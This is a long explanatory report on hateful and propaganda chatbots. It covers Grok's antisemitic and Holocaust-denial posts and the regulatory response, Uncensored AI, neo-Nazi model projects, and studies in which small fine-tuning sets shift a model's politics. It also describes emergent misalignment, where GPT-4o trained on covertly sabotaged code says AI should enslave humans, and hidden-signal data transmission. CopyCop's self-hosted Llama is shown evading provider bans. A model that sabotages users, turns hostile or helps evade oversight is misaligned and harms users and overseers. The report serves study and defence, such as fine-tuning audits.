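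xAI could have foreseen this by July, after two embarrassments with the same prompt and a promise of better review. It does not seem to have had many people to do the reviewing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, according to NPR, but then restored it in a narrower form. The Decoder found that the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims and now required empirical evidence for them, "rather than anecdotal claims". Grok was also to treat the views of X users as biased, along with those of the media. So xAI kept its policy and tried to limit the side effects.

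Deleting the posts did not end their effect on Grok either. On 9 July Musk introduced a newer model, Grok 4, which could search the internet. When users asked for its surname, it searched, found jokes about the previous day's scandal and replied "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI described both faults in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced, and said it had adjusted the prompts again.

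In November Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok's account later posted that this was wrong and that the reply had been deleted (Davies, 2026, *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*).

### What governments did about Grok

Turkey reacted fastest, restricting access to Grok within a day or so of the July posts, though it objected that posts had insulted the Turkish president. On 9 July Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate the antisemitic posts. The Commission answered that X had a duty to assess Grok's risks because Grok is part of X, according to Euronews (2025). That duty comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July.

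After that the pace slowed. On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information about the antisemitic posts. In November its spokesman called Grok's output "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). The Commission did not open a formal investigation of Grok until 26 January 2026, after Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to illegal content in general but gives manipulated sexual images as its example. The fuller press release, which IT-Online reprinted, mentions the antisemitic posts only as background, so they may play little part in any decision.

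The Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December 2026, almost 17 months after the July posts. Vergnolle, who studied X's compliance, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. If the Commission agrees that the reports should have covered it, platforms will find it harder to leave out a built-in chatbot. A ruling in 2027 can only affect later bots, but a proper assessment of Grok before July 2025 might have caught the problem.

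France has gone further, because Holocaust denial is a crime there. Paris prosecutors had been investigating X over its algorithm since January 2025, and they added Grok's Auschwitz post to the investigation that November. They searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview in April, but he did not appear. In May they handed the case to investigating judges. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the list of suspected offences, which includes contesting crimes against humanity with the help of Grok and several offences related to sexual images and data.

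The prosecutor also asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation is a step towards a possible trial. In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack".

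The US military became a customer of xAI when it signed a deal with the company around the time of the Brussels meeting (Swindle, 2025, *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*). On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon announced a version of the chatbot called Grok for Government on its internal AI platform, which has 1.7 million users (Gil, 2026, *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’*).

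xAI, not any of these governments, stopped the posts of July 2025. It operated the bot and owned the platform, and it had its own reputation to protect. No app store, cloud host or payment firm appears to have stepped in during those 16 hours, and they would have had little time to.

### Uncensored AI and the screenshot as evidence

Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded Uncensored AI in Omaha, Nebraska, in February 2023. The company promises "unfiltered information" and markets its chatbot as an alternative to ChatGPT. In June 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news and information sources, reported that influencers were using the bot's answers to support conspiracy theories. In the Euronews article *Uncensored AI*, Thomas and Schumann describe NewsGuard's findings and add their own tests.

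Influencers ask the bot about disputed events and post screenshots of its answers on X. Sulaiman Ahmed asked it who had killed Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist, and the answer was Israeli intelligence or its proxies. US authorities have identified a 22-year-old from Utah as the alleged killer. Matt Wallace posted that the bot had linked two attempts on Trump's life to a government programme. Mike Engleman shared an answer containing the claim that the Democratic Party had rigged the presidential election through illegal ballots.

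Euronews puts the three men's combined following on X at 3.4 million. Their direct audience is well below that, because many people may follow more than one of them and most followers do not see any given post. Neither NewsGuard's findings nor the Euronews tests show how many readers believed the answers.

The bot has only predicted a likely answer, without investigating anything, but the screenshots are somewhat persuasive because they look like the result of an inquiry. The reader sees a question and a confident reply from a machine with no obvious stake in the matter.

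In the Euronews tests, it called the great replacement a "documented policy" of the EU, denied that the Holocaust happened and claimed that the EU rigs elections in its member states. It swore a lot and called people who disagreed "sheep". Thomas and Schumann do not give the number of attempts, but say that most answers were conspiracy theories and that the same question sometimes got a thoughtful, balanced reply. This variation is useful to influencers, who can keep asking until they get a suitable answer and post only that one. There is no evidence on whether the three did this.

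It is also unclear how far the company wanted these particular answers. Arya has a list of instructions and an owner who stands by them. Uncensored AI advertises a lack of censorship, which could mean only that its model does not refuse questions. But removing a model's refusals would not normally make it call people sheep. The insults look like the effect of a system prompt, though no one has published one. The company did not reply when Thomas and Schumann asked for comment.

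Uncensored AI's founders could change the bot at any time. A model developer, web host or payment firm might also have grounds to cut the company off, but the published accounts do not identify any of them or describe anyone trying. X is the only other party with an obvious way to intervene, and it would have to act on the influencers' posts. Closing Uncensored AI would not remove the existing screenshots.

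### Amateur projects: 4chan's LLaMA bots and FuehrerLLM

People without a company have tried to build such chatbots too. The best-documented attempts began in early 2023, when Meta released a model called LLaMA to approved applicants only. Within a week, someone had posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) describes how users then wrote guides to running the model and, within about two weeks, were posting screenshots of altered versions that produced antisemitic conspiracy theories. It also describes users who made characters that caricatured a Black woman and a young left-winger, using either LLaMA or Character.AI, a hosted service for building chatbot personalities.

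Meta asked for the download link to be removed, but altered copies kept circulating. Character.AI had more control because it could delete any character on its service, but Siegel does not report whether it did.

The screenshots are weak evidence of technical skill. Siegel acknowledges that nobody knew how the users had altered the models, and a few lines of instructions could have produced the same text without retraining. Siegel also expects such models to get better at producing violent material the more people use them, but a downloaded model does not improve with use, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again.

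Koblentz-Stenzler, who monitored far-right sites between April and July 2023, found users sharing fine-tuning guides and ready-made models with no safeguards, including GPT-4chan, which Hugging Face had blocked a year earlier. The owner of 8kun, another message board with a long record of extremism, set out to train a chatbot on the board's own posts. When WIRED looked at the chatbot's public answers in early 2024, they were practically incoherent.

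FuehrerLLM is a more recent and more ambitious plan to build a language model that promotes Nazi ideology, aimed at recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. It would include a game environment and may be funded through cryptocurrency. Sarah Womer, an analyst of open-source intelligence (research using publicly available information), found the project in February 2026 and described it on LinkedIn. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarises her post.

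Womer observed only publicity for an early-stage project and a page on X that claimed to be automated by "FuehrerAI". A person, or an ordinary chatbot with a short prompt, could have written the page's posts. The summary does not mention anyone testing a working model, counting its users or finding a finished game or currency. Small Wars Journal nevertheless compares the project's design to Islamic State's digital networks, which seems premature for something that may not exist yet.

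The cryptocurrency plan makes sense as a precaution. Payment firms and web hosts have cut off extremist groups before, and a project that raises its own money and spreads its software over many computers would depend on them less. For now, FuehrerLLM still needs X to reach the public, and X could remove the page, though Small Wars Journal does not report that it has.

A neo-Nazi group has little need to build its own model. In late 2025, researchers at the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremist media, found custom chatbots with names such as "Fuhrer AI" that imitate Hitler and promote his ideology, according to The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025). 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reported that Rinaldo Nazzaro, founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base, told his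 followers to use an "uncensored" model that a company already offered.

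## Experiments in shifting a model's politics with a small training set

Gab put Arya's opinions in a system prompt, while Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning on millions of forum posts. Researchers have since shifted a model's politics by fine-tuning it on only a few dozen to a few hundred short texts. The model's answers can change even on subjects the texts don't mention.

### From openly political data to economics answers

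In an early demonstration in 2023, the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model on right-leaning answers to make RightWingGPT. The resulting model gave right-leaning answers, so the leftward tilt that Rozado and others had found in ChatGPT was not a fixed property of the technology.

A year later, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, reported that training a model on a small number of slanted answers about one topic also changed its answers on unrelated topics. The data covered subjects such as immigration, race and crime, and its political purpose would have been obvious to anyone who looked at it.

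Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested training data that few people would object to. They had Anthropic's Claude answer 200 technical economics questions three times, once from the perspective of a right-leaning school of economics, once from that of a left-leaning school, and once as a balanced textbook would. They told Claude to leave out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose moderation check passed all three.

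They did the same with other subjects. One pair of datasets held 100 short exchanges about music, favoring country in one version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. Another pair gave practical business and finance advice. A set of 50 answers about workplace policy imitated a human resources consultant strongly committed to diversity and inclusion.

In nearly every case the model's answers also moved on subjects that the training data never touched. Graham and colleagues call this *ideological generalisation*.

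### How far the answers moved

To measure the effect, Graham and colleagues asked each model open questions in ten areas, including criminal justice, the environment, history before 1900 and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge. It gave each answer a lean score from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift is a simple difference:

shift = mean lean after fine-tuning − mean lean before fine-tuning

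A negative shift is a move to the right. One check used text written by people, 147 questions and answers about tax and economic policy that three right-leaning American think tanks had published. Training on this text moved the mean lean of GPT-4.1's answers about the environment from 0.63 to 0.49, a shift of −0.14, which took them from mildly left-leaning to roughly neutral. Training on 92 items from two left-leaning think tanks moved answers about non-Western politics from 0.55 to 0.72, a shift of +0.17.

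The economics answers that Claude wrote produced larger shifts. Averaged over the ten areas, the right-leaning set moved GPT-4.1 by −0.20 and the left-leaning set by +0.20, and all ten areas moved in the expected direction with both sets. The largest single shift was −0.32, on criminal justice. Answers to control questions about hobbies and games moved by only −0.02 and +0.05. The business advice had about two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect of the academic economics, and the workplace advice moved the model left by about 0.15.

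The training also shifted answers to questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" and similar options 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for models trained on left-leaning economics. Economic views have no bearing on these choices, which suggests that part of the effect comes from stronger word associations rather than a change in political views.

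### Hard-right and hard-left questions

A model can lean right or left without being hateful, so Graham and colleagues wrote two more sets of 85 questions to draw out extreme answers. The hard-right set covered race science, antisemitism, hostility to transgender people and white nationalism. The hard-left set covered revolutionary violence and the denial of communist atrocities. The extremism scores run from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme) and are separate from the lean scores.

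| Training data | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Music, right-coded | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music, left-coded | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The right-coded music model answered a plain question about Jewish people with an old trope about Jewish power. The right-leaning economics model, asked about Black people, attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. The left-leaning economics model argued that peaceful movements often win only symbolic gains, and the left-coded music model described some landlords as parasites. Some questions were requests for the best case for an extreme position, so not every high score reflects a view the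 model would have offered unprompted.

For economics, the table is weaker evidence than it first appears. Training on balanced answers raised the hard-right score exactly as much as training on right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning model scored slightly higher on the hard-left questions than on the hard-right ones. Much of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind, which can make a model less likely to push back. Graham and colleagues later repeated the hard-right questions, but not the hard-left ones, with more answers per question. The right-leaning model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, against 0.14 for the original, so the slant did seem to add to the increase.

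The result for right-coded music, 0.65, is much stronger, and curtness can't account for most of it. The music data consisted of very short answers, and the scoring guide puts a refusal without an explanation near the middle of the scale, so a model that had only learned to be curt would score worse. But the model trained on left-coded music, where the answers were just as short, reached only 0.28 on the same questions.

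Answers expressing a taste for country music had more effect than answers about economics. The difference in style may have mattered more than the subject, since the music answers were personal and opinionated while the economics answers were dry and academic. Graham and colleagues did find that rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly style reduced the average shift.

### Training compared with prompting

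An operator who wants a slanted chatbot could put slanted answers in the system prompt instead of training the model. Graham and colleagues tested this by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and telling it to keep the same style and values on all topics.

On new questions about economics, examples in the prompt moved the average nearly as much as training did (−0.21 compared with −0.26 for the right-leaning examples). Outside economics, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the average by about +0.15, roughly three-quarters as much as training did. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by about −0.01, compared with about −0.20 for training.

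Graham and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a prompt as a quick check of which way fine-tuning will push a model. That would have worked for the left-leaning economics data. For the right-leaning data, it would have given almost no warning of the shift, and on criminal justice it pointed in the wrong direction. GPT-4.1 already leans somewhat left, and five examples may be too few to overcome that.

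The comparison is also between five examples and 200, so it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the number of examples. It also provides little evidence about prompts like Gab's, which stated the desired opinions outright. Graham and colleagues did try a prompt describing a market-minded economist, and the model picked up the economist's tone more than the views.

### Can a language model judge another model's politics?

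GPT-4.1 scored answers from altered versions of itself, and it may have political leanings of its own. If it scores every answer slightly too far to the left, the error cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other, but an error that affects some kinds of answer more than others does not.

Three other models rescored the economics results, and their scores matched GPT-4.1's on the direction of at least 97% of the clear shifts. The scores differed more on size. The average for the left-leaning economics model ranged from +0.15 when Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring to +0.24 when GPT-4o did, so it is unsafe to conclude from these scores that one side's data had a stronger effect than the other's.

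Graham and colleagues also used tests that need no judge. In one, each model chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to 159 questions. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded answer 70% of the time, the right-leaning economics model 42% and the left-leaning one 86%. The test initially listed the right-coded answer first every time, and the models favoured whichever answer was listed first. Showing both orders reduced the right-leaning model's measured shift from 38 points to 27.

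Another test was the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, and so did the right-leaning economics model, though less strongly. The left-leaning economics model agreed most with Die Linke, the party furthest to the left. The right-coded music model matched the far-right AfD on 89% of the available points, so the music data had moved the model much further right than the right-leaning economics data had.

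The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google. The right-leaning economics data moved it by −0.04 and the left-leaning data by +0.09. But the balanced data moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did. On the forced choices, however, the right-leaning version moved further right than the balanced one. These results support the leftward effect of the economics data better than the rightward one.

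*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) is a useful warning against reading too much into a change in a model's answers. Terry fine-tuned two copies of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, each on fewer than 100 statements of a favourite team. One copy's statements named teams from the American South, and the other's named teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the first copy would become more conservative and the second more liberal.

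Both copies changed in much the same way, becoming more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. The southern copy sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original almost always gave 9. When it was asked to explain the rating, one response read, "My response should have been a 9". Terry suggests that the training may only have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Graham and colleagues have better evidence of a political effect in GPT-4.1, because training it on opposite answers to the same questions moved it in opposite directions.

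### Insecure code and general hostility

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects involved programming rather than politics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and some praised Nazi ideology.

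Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of eight questions, the altered GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate for an altered GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They think the implied intent matters, because in the original data the assistant quietly sabotages a user who trusts it.

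They also compared the insecure-code model with an unrestricted model, which complied with harmful requests but showed no broad hostility. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests, yet it gave hostile answers to harmless ones. A company that tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests could easily miss this hostility, though it would catch the unrestricted model.

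Training on political data has a more orderly effect. The economics models mostly gave coherent answers with a recognisable outlook, and their training data contained no sabotage. In the work of Graham and colleagues, the result closest to emergent misalignment came from training on false, pseudoscientific advice about food safety. This raised the hard-right score to 0.63 and the hard-left score to 0.60, although the data had no political content. It also cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 16 percentage points, so some of the effect may be general damage to the model.

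Newer models may be less susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and scored abuse and discrimination separately. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For abusive content, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.64, meaning its rate of abusive answers rose almost two-thirds of the way from its starting point to 100%. Google's newer Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.05, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did not change. But Qwen3.8 has an unusual internal design, and the training method may have left much of the model untouched. Ministral also lost some general ability, which could have inflated its score.

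Domingues and colleagues also found that the usual test, a set of eight standard questions, can miss an increase in discrimination, the change that matters most for hateful output. Across their eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on their scale.

### Why unrelated answers move together

A plausible explanation is that political opinions are correlated in the text used for pretraining. For example, people who write in favour of lower taxes are more likely than average to write in favour of longer prison sentences. If a model represents those opinions with some of the same internal features, training that strengthens one will tend to strengthen the other.

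*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for shared features. The researchers compared left-tuned and right-tuned versions of four small open-weight models. About 4% of neurons (small computing units) differed between the two versions regardless of topic. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-tuned model into the original, its answers moved right on all the topics. Freezing these neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread of the political shift to other topics, but only by 20% on average.

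*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to a kind of character or role. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned.

A company could build this kind of block into its own fine-tuning service. Nobody has yet reported whether it would stop a political shift, which may depend on different features. It would not stop someone from deliberately fine-tuning a downloaded model to have a political slant, unless the developer had built a lasting defence into the weights.

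### What a company that sells fine-tuning can check

OpenAI had several chances to stop the GPT-4.1 models that Graham and colleagues made, because it received the training files, ran the training and hosted the results. The files passed its moderation check because such a check looks for hateful or violent text, not dry answers about the tax base. The slant comes from 200 answers that all lean the same way, so nobody can see it by examining them one at a time.

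Reading the whole file would reveal the lean, but a think tank or a business school might have a good reason to train a model on free-market economics. Rejecting every slanted file would turn away many honest customers. That rule would also have missed the balanced economics answers, which still moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. No reader could have found anything wrong with the remaining numbers, but training on them could still make another model misaligned. This is an unlikely way to attack a commercial service, because the attacker may first need a misaligned model of the same type.

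The alternative is to examine the finished model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 for this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. It could read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. They tried it on eight harmful fine-tunes, all of which had passed basic moderation, and five harmless ones.

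With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 23.1% when it could only read the training data. When it could only question the models, it caught 1.4%, because it couldn't target its questions without seeing the data. In a separate test, a second auditor that reviewed ten earlier audits caught 49.4% with no false alarms.

Because most customers are honest, even a 1% false alarm rate could mean that most flagged jobs are harmless. Suppose a company handles 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are malicious. The auditor would catch about 56 of those and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The 1% is also uncertain, since it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. One of the five was trained on Kashmiri, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, which made it look riskier. Speakers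 of small languages could therefore face more than their share of false alarms.

One of the eight harmful cases was the insecure-code model, but none was a political shift, so the 56.2% doesn't measure how often an auditor would catch the right-coded music model. In principle a company could catch it by asking the model the same political questions before and after training, as Graham and colleagues did. This need not take much computing time. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which checks models for tampering on particular tasks, reports that auditing one more model takes about 13 minutes on a single high-end chip, once the original model's answers have been recorded.

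OpenAI would still have to decide what to reject. A model that disparages Jewish people when asked about them is clearly its business, but a customer's views on tax are not. A model's answers to questions like those in the hard-right and hard-left sets are therefore a better basis for refusing service than its average political lean.

A company could also dilute the data. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, the average leftward shift halved to +0.10 and the rightward shift shrank to −0.02. On the repeated hard-right questions, the right-leaning model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, still above the original model's 0.14.

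Graham and colleagues, unlike Kilcher, did not release their altered models. They published the training data and test questions so that others could study the effect, and accepted that this carried some risk of misuse. Anyone repeating the work on GPT-4.1 would have to go through OpenAI, which could add any of these checks. The Gemma versions took little more than an hour of computing on one chip, and no company had to approve the data.

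## CopyCop: a propaganda network that runs its own copies of an open-weight model

Propagandists who use a hosted model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 depend on the company's permission. In 2024 a pro-Russian network appears to have ended this dependence by setting up its own server to run altered copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The security firm Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop. The press more often uses Microsoft's name, Storm-1516, which usually refers to a wider operation that includes faked videos and sympathetic influencers.

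### Invented newspapers

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes the first twelve sites the firm found, with names like the Boston Times, the Miami Chronicle and the London Crier. They had strong technical links to DC Weekly, a site associated with John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow in 2016.

The operators copied articles from real outlets, including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix. A language model then rewrote each article and translated it where necessary. Most sites posted new articles every hour. By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DC Weekly.

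The slant came from the prompt, as it did with Gab's Arya. The operators sometimes published the prompt by mistake. More than 90 articles on one site still contained an instruction to rewrite the text from a conservative position, against President Macron's liberal policies and in favour of working-class French citizens. Another article contained a note that Republicans, Trump and Russia were to be presented favourably, and Democrats, Biden and big corporations unfavourably.

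Most of these articles are there to make a site look like a working newspaper, so that a hoax placed among them seems more credible. People, not the model, wrote most of the hoaxes. In April 2024 the London Crier falsely reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a former home of King Charles for £20 million, and one social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day.

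The network set up more than 300 sites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At least 141 posed as French news outlets, and 94 targeted Germany's federal election. Of 35 new American sites, only six had carried one of the network's own stories or appeared on social media. The rest were republishing rewritten news, apparently until the operators needed them.

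Recorded Future believes the network mainly aims to weaken support for Ukraine and deepen political divisions in the countries that back it. The examples that follow contain little hate speech. Its American sites covered gun control, immigration and reparations for slavery. One Canadian site posed as a grassroots movement for Alberta's independence and accused the federal government of stealing the province's wealth. A French site published a forged WhatsApp chat in which judges and ministers supposedly planned to arrest Marine Le Pen and other right-wing politicians.

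### The money from military intelligence

In October 2024 the Washington Post described more than 150 documents it had received from a European intelligence service. They recorded payments to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022 onwards by Yury Khoroshenky, an officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Khoroshenky worked under a cover name as deputy director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute that also directed and subsidised Dougan.

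When the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute on 31 December 2024, it similarly found that the GRU had directed and funded the institute's use of AI tools to produce disinformation. France's agency for detecting foreign interference also holds that Unit 29155 coordinates Storm-1516, according to the Odessa Journal.

More evidence came out in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. The data came from an anonymous source, but the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples of it against other records, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in it (Bernhard, 2026, *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*). Spot checks can't rule out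 a few forged files, but the leak matches the earlier documents about the officer, the institute and the payments.

Dougan told the Post that nobody sends him money, that the documents must be fabricated and that he was not behind sites such as DC Weekly. Seven months earlier, in a published reply to the New York Times, he had said he owned several of the sites but denied they were a Russian operation.

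### From OpenAI's models to Llama 3

In its first report, Recorded Future said CopyCop was very likely using OpenAI's models. In the spring of 2024, the sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems. The Sun Journal article doesn't name the companies or explain whether one of them had closed an account. Dougan asked the institute to pay for a powerful server that could generate its own text, and it was running by that summer.

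USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference* reproduces the Treasury's explanation that the institute built the server to avoid foreign web hosts that would have blocked its work. Clint Watts, who heads Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Post that doing more in-house made Dougan harder to detect and cut off.

Recorded Future found several clues to what was running on the server:

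- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune Western models.
- In March 2025 a web address tied to Dougan showed a login page for a program that people use to chat with privately run models.
- In June 2025 Dougan told a French television channel that he ran his own models. A script visible in the broadcast called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.
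- A message left in an article from February 2025 gave January 2023 as the date when the model's knowledge ended. For the Llama model that Recorded Future considers the best match, the date is March 2023.

From this and the other evidence, Recorded Future concludes that CopyCop is "very likely" using unrestricted models on its own machines. It is less sure which models, but suggests two altered versions of Llama 3, each with eight billion weights.

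The broader conclusion is well supported, because Dougan's statements, the software and the Treasury's account of the server all agree. Recorded Future's identification of the two versions is closer to an educated guess. It picked them because they were the most popular unrestricted versions, and it acknowledges that models often get their own cut-off dates wrong. It also names the base model as Llama 3.1 at one point, although both versions have Llama 3 in their names.

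Nobody has shown that Dougan went on to fine-tune a model on TASS articles. He had a reason to, since he complained at the round table that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". Without such training, the operators have to supply the slant in each prompt.

Stripping out a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future found that the network had published articles containing replies from the model, with a statement that the text was unclear and a question about the format the user wanted. It argues that the private models make these mistakes harder to avoid. The private models may contribute, but the network was already leaving its prompts in published articles when it apparently used OpenAI's models, so nobody there seems to have been reading the articles before publication in either period.

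### What OpenAI could see in other operations

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that belong to influence operations, and its reports show how much the operators reveal through their use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group promoting a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location because OpenAI does not serve Russia, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker had written the posts. One repeatedly asked for summaries, in Russian, of posts from a dozen political Telegram channels, which gave OpenAI a list of channels to look into.

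Another group asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks and used it to polish internal work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

Some ChatGPT users reveal even more to OpenAI. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named Dark Clark. Its members used ChatGPT to write reports on wages and on whom to hire and fire. OpenAI concluded from these reports that the Russians were probably running the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose local staff seem not to have known whom they worked for.

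A single request would often not be enough to identify a propaganda operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that much hostile activity consists of tasks that could equally be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. CopyCop's basic request, to rewrite a news story in a conservative tone, is one such task. But a company that hosts the model can also see a few linked accounts sending the same instruction with thousands of articles, around the clock.

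OpenAI can stop an operation from using its models, but it can't stop the rest of the operation. The Burke Institute's website did not depend on ChatGPT, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere. The Telegram channels, most of which had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, could continue with another model or with human writers.

A ban can also come late. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, Dark Clark spread a fake recording about a plan to cut off the water supply to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. OpenAI announced the shutdown in October. It rated the operation's impact at 5 out of 6, while most of the campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2.

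CopyCop runs the model on its own server, so no AI company receives the prompts. Outsiders have to infer them from the published articles, and they learned about the server only from intelligence documents, Dougan's boasts and a hack.

Meta has no more control over a copy of Llama in Moscow than EleutherAI had over GPT-4chan, regardless of what Llama's licence forbids. According to Carrier Management (2026), Meta declined to answer a reporter's question about developers' responsibility for the misuse of open models and pointed to its safety tools and its guide to responsible use.

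### Blocks, exposure and sanctions

The operation could still be disrupted at later stages, starting with its websites. In the spring of 2024, the domain of the Chicago Chronicle, one of Dougan's sites, was blocked, and he had to find a new domain for DC Weekly. The new server let him restart one blocked domain and add many more sites. "We will not be beaten," Khoroshenky told the head of the institute.

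The network also kept expanding after it was publicly exposed. Recorded Future published its first report on 9 May 2024, and the network registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The new sites came with more than 1,000 invented journalists (Recorded Future, 2024). A language model makes sites easy to replace because it can quickly fill a new one with articles and staff biographies.

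From March 2025 the operators also put copies of French sites at the addresses of other sites in the network, so that a copy would survive if one domain went down. But they still rely on Western companies. Recorded Future traced the 35 American sites to a server owned by Akamai, an American hosting firm that could switch it off.

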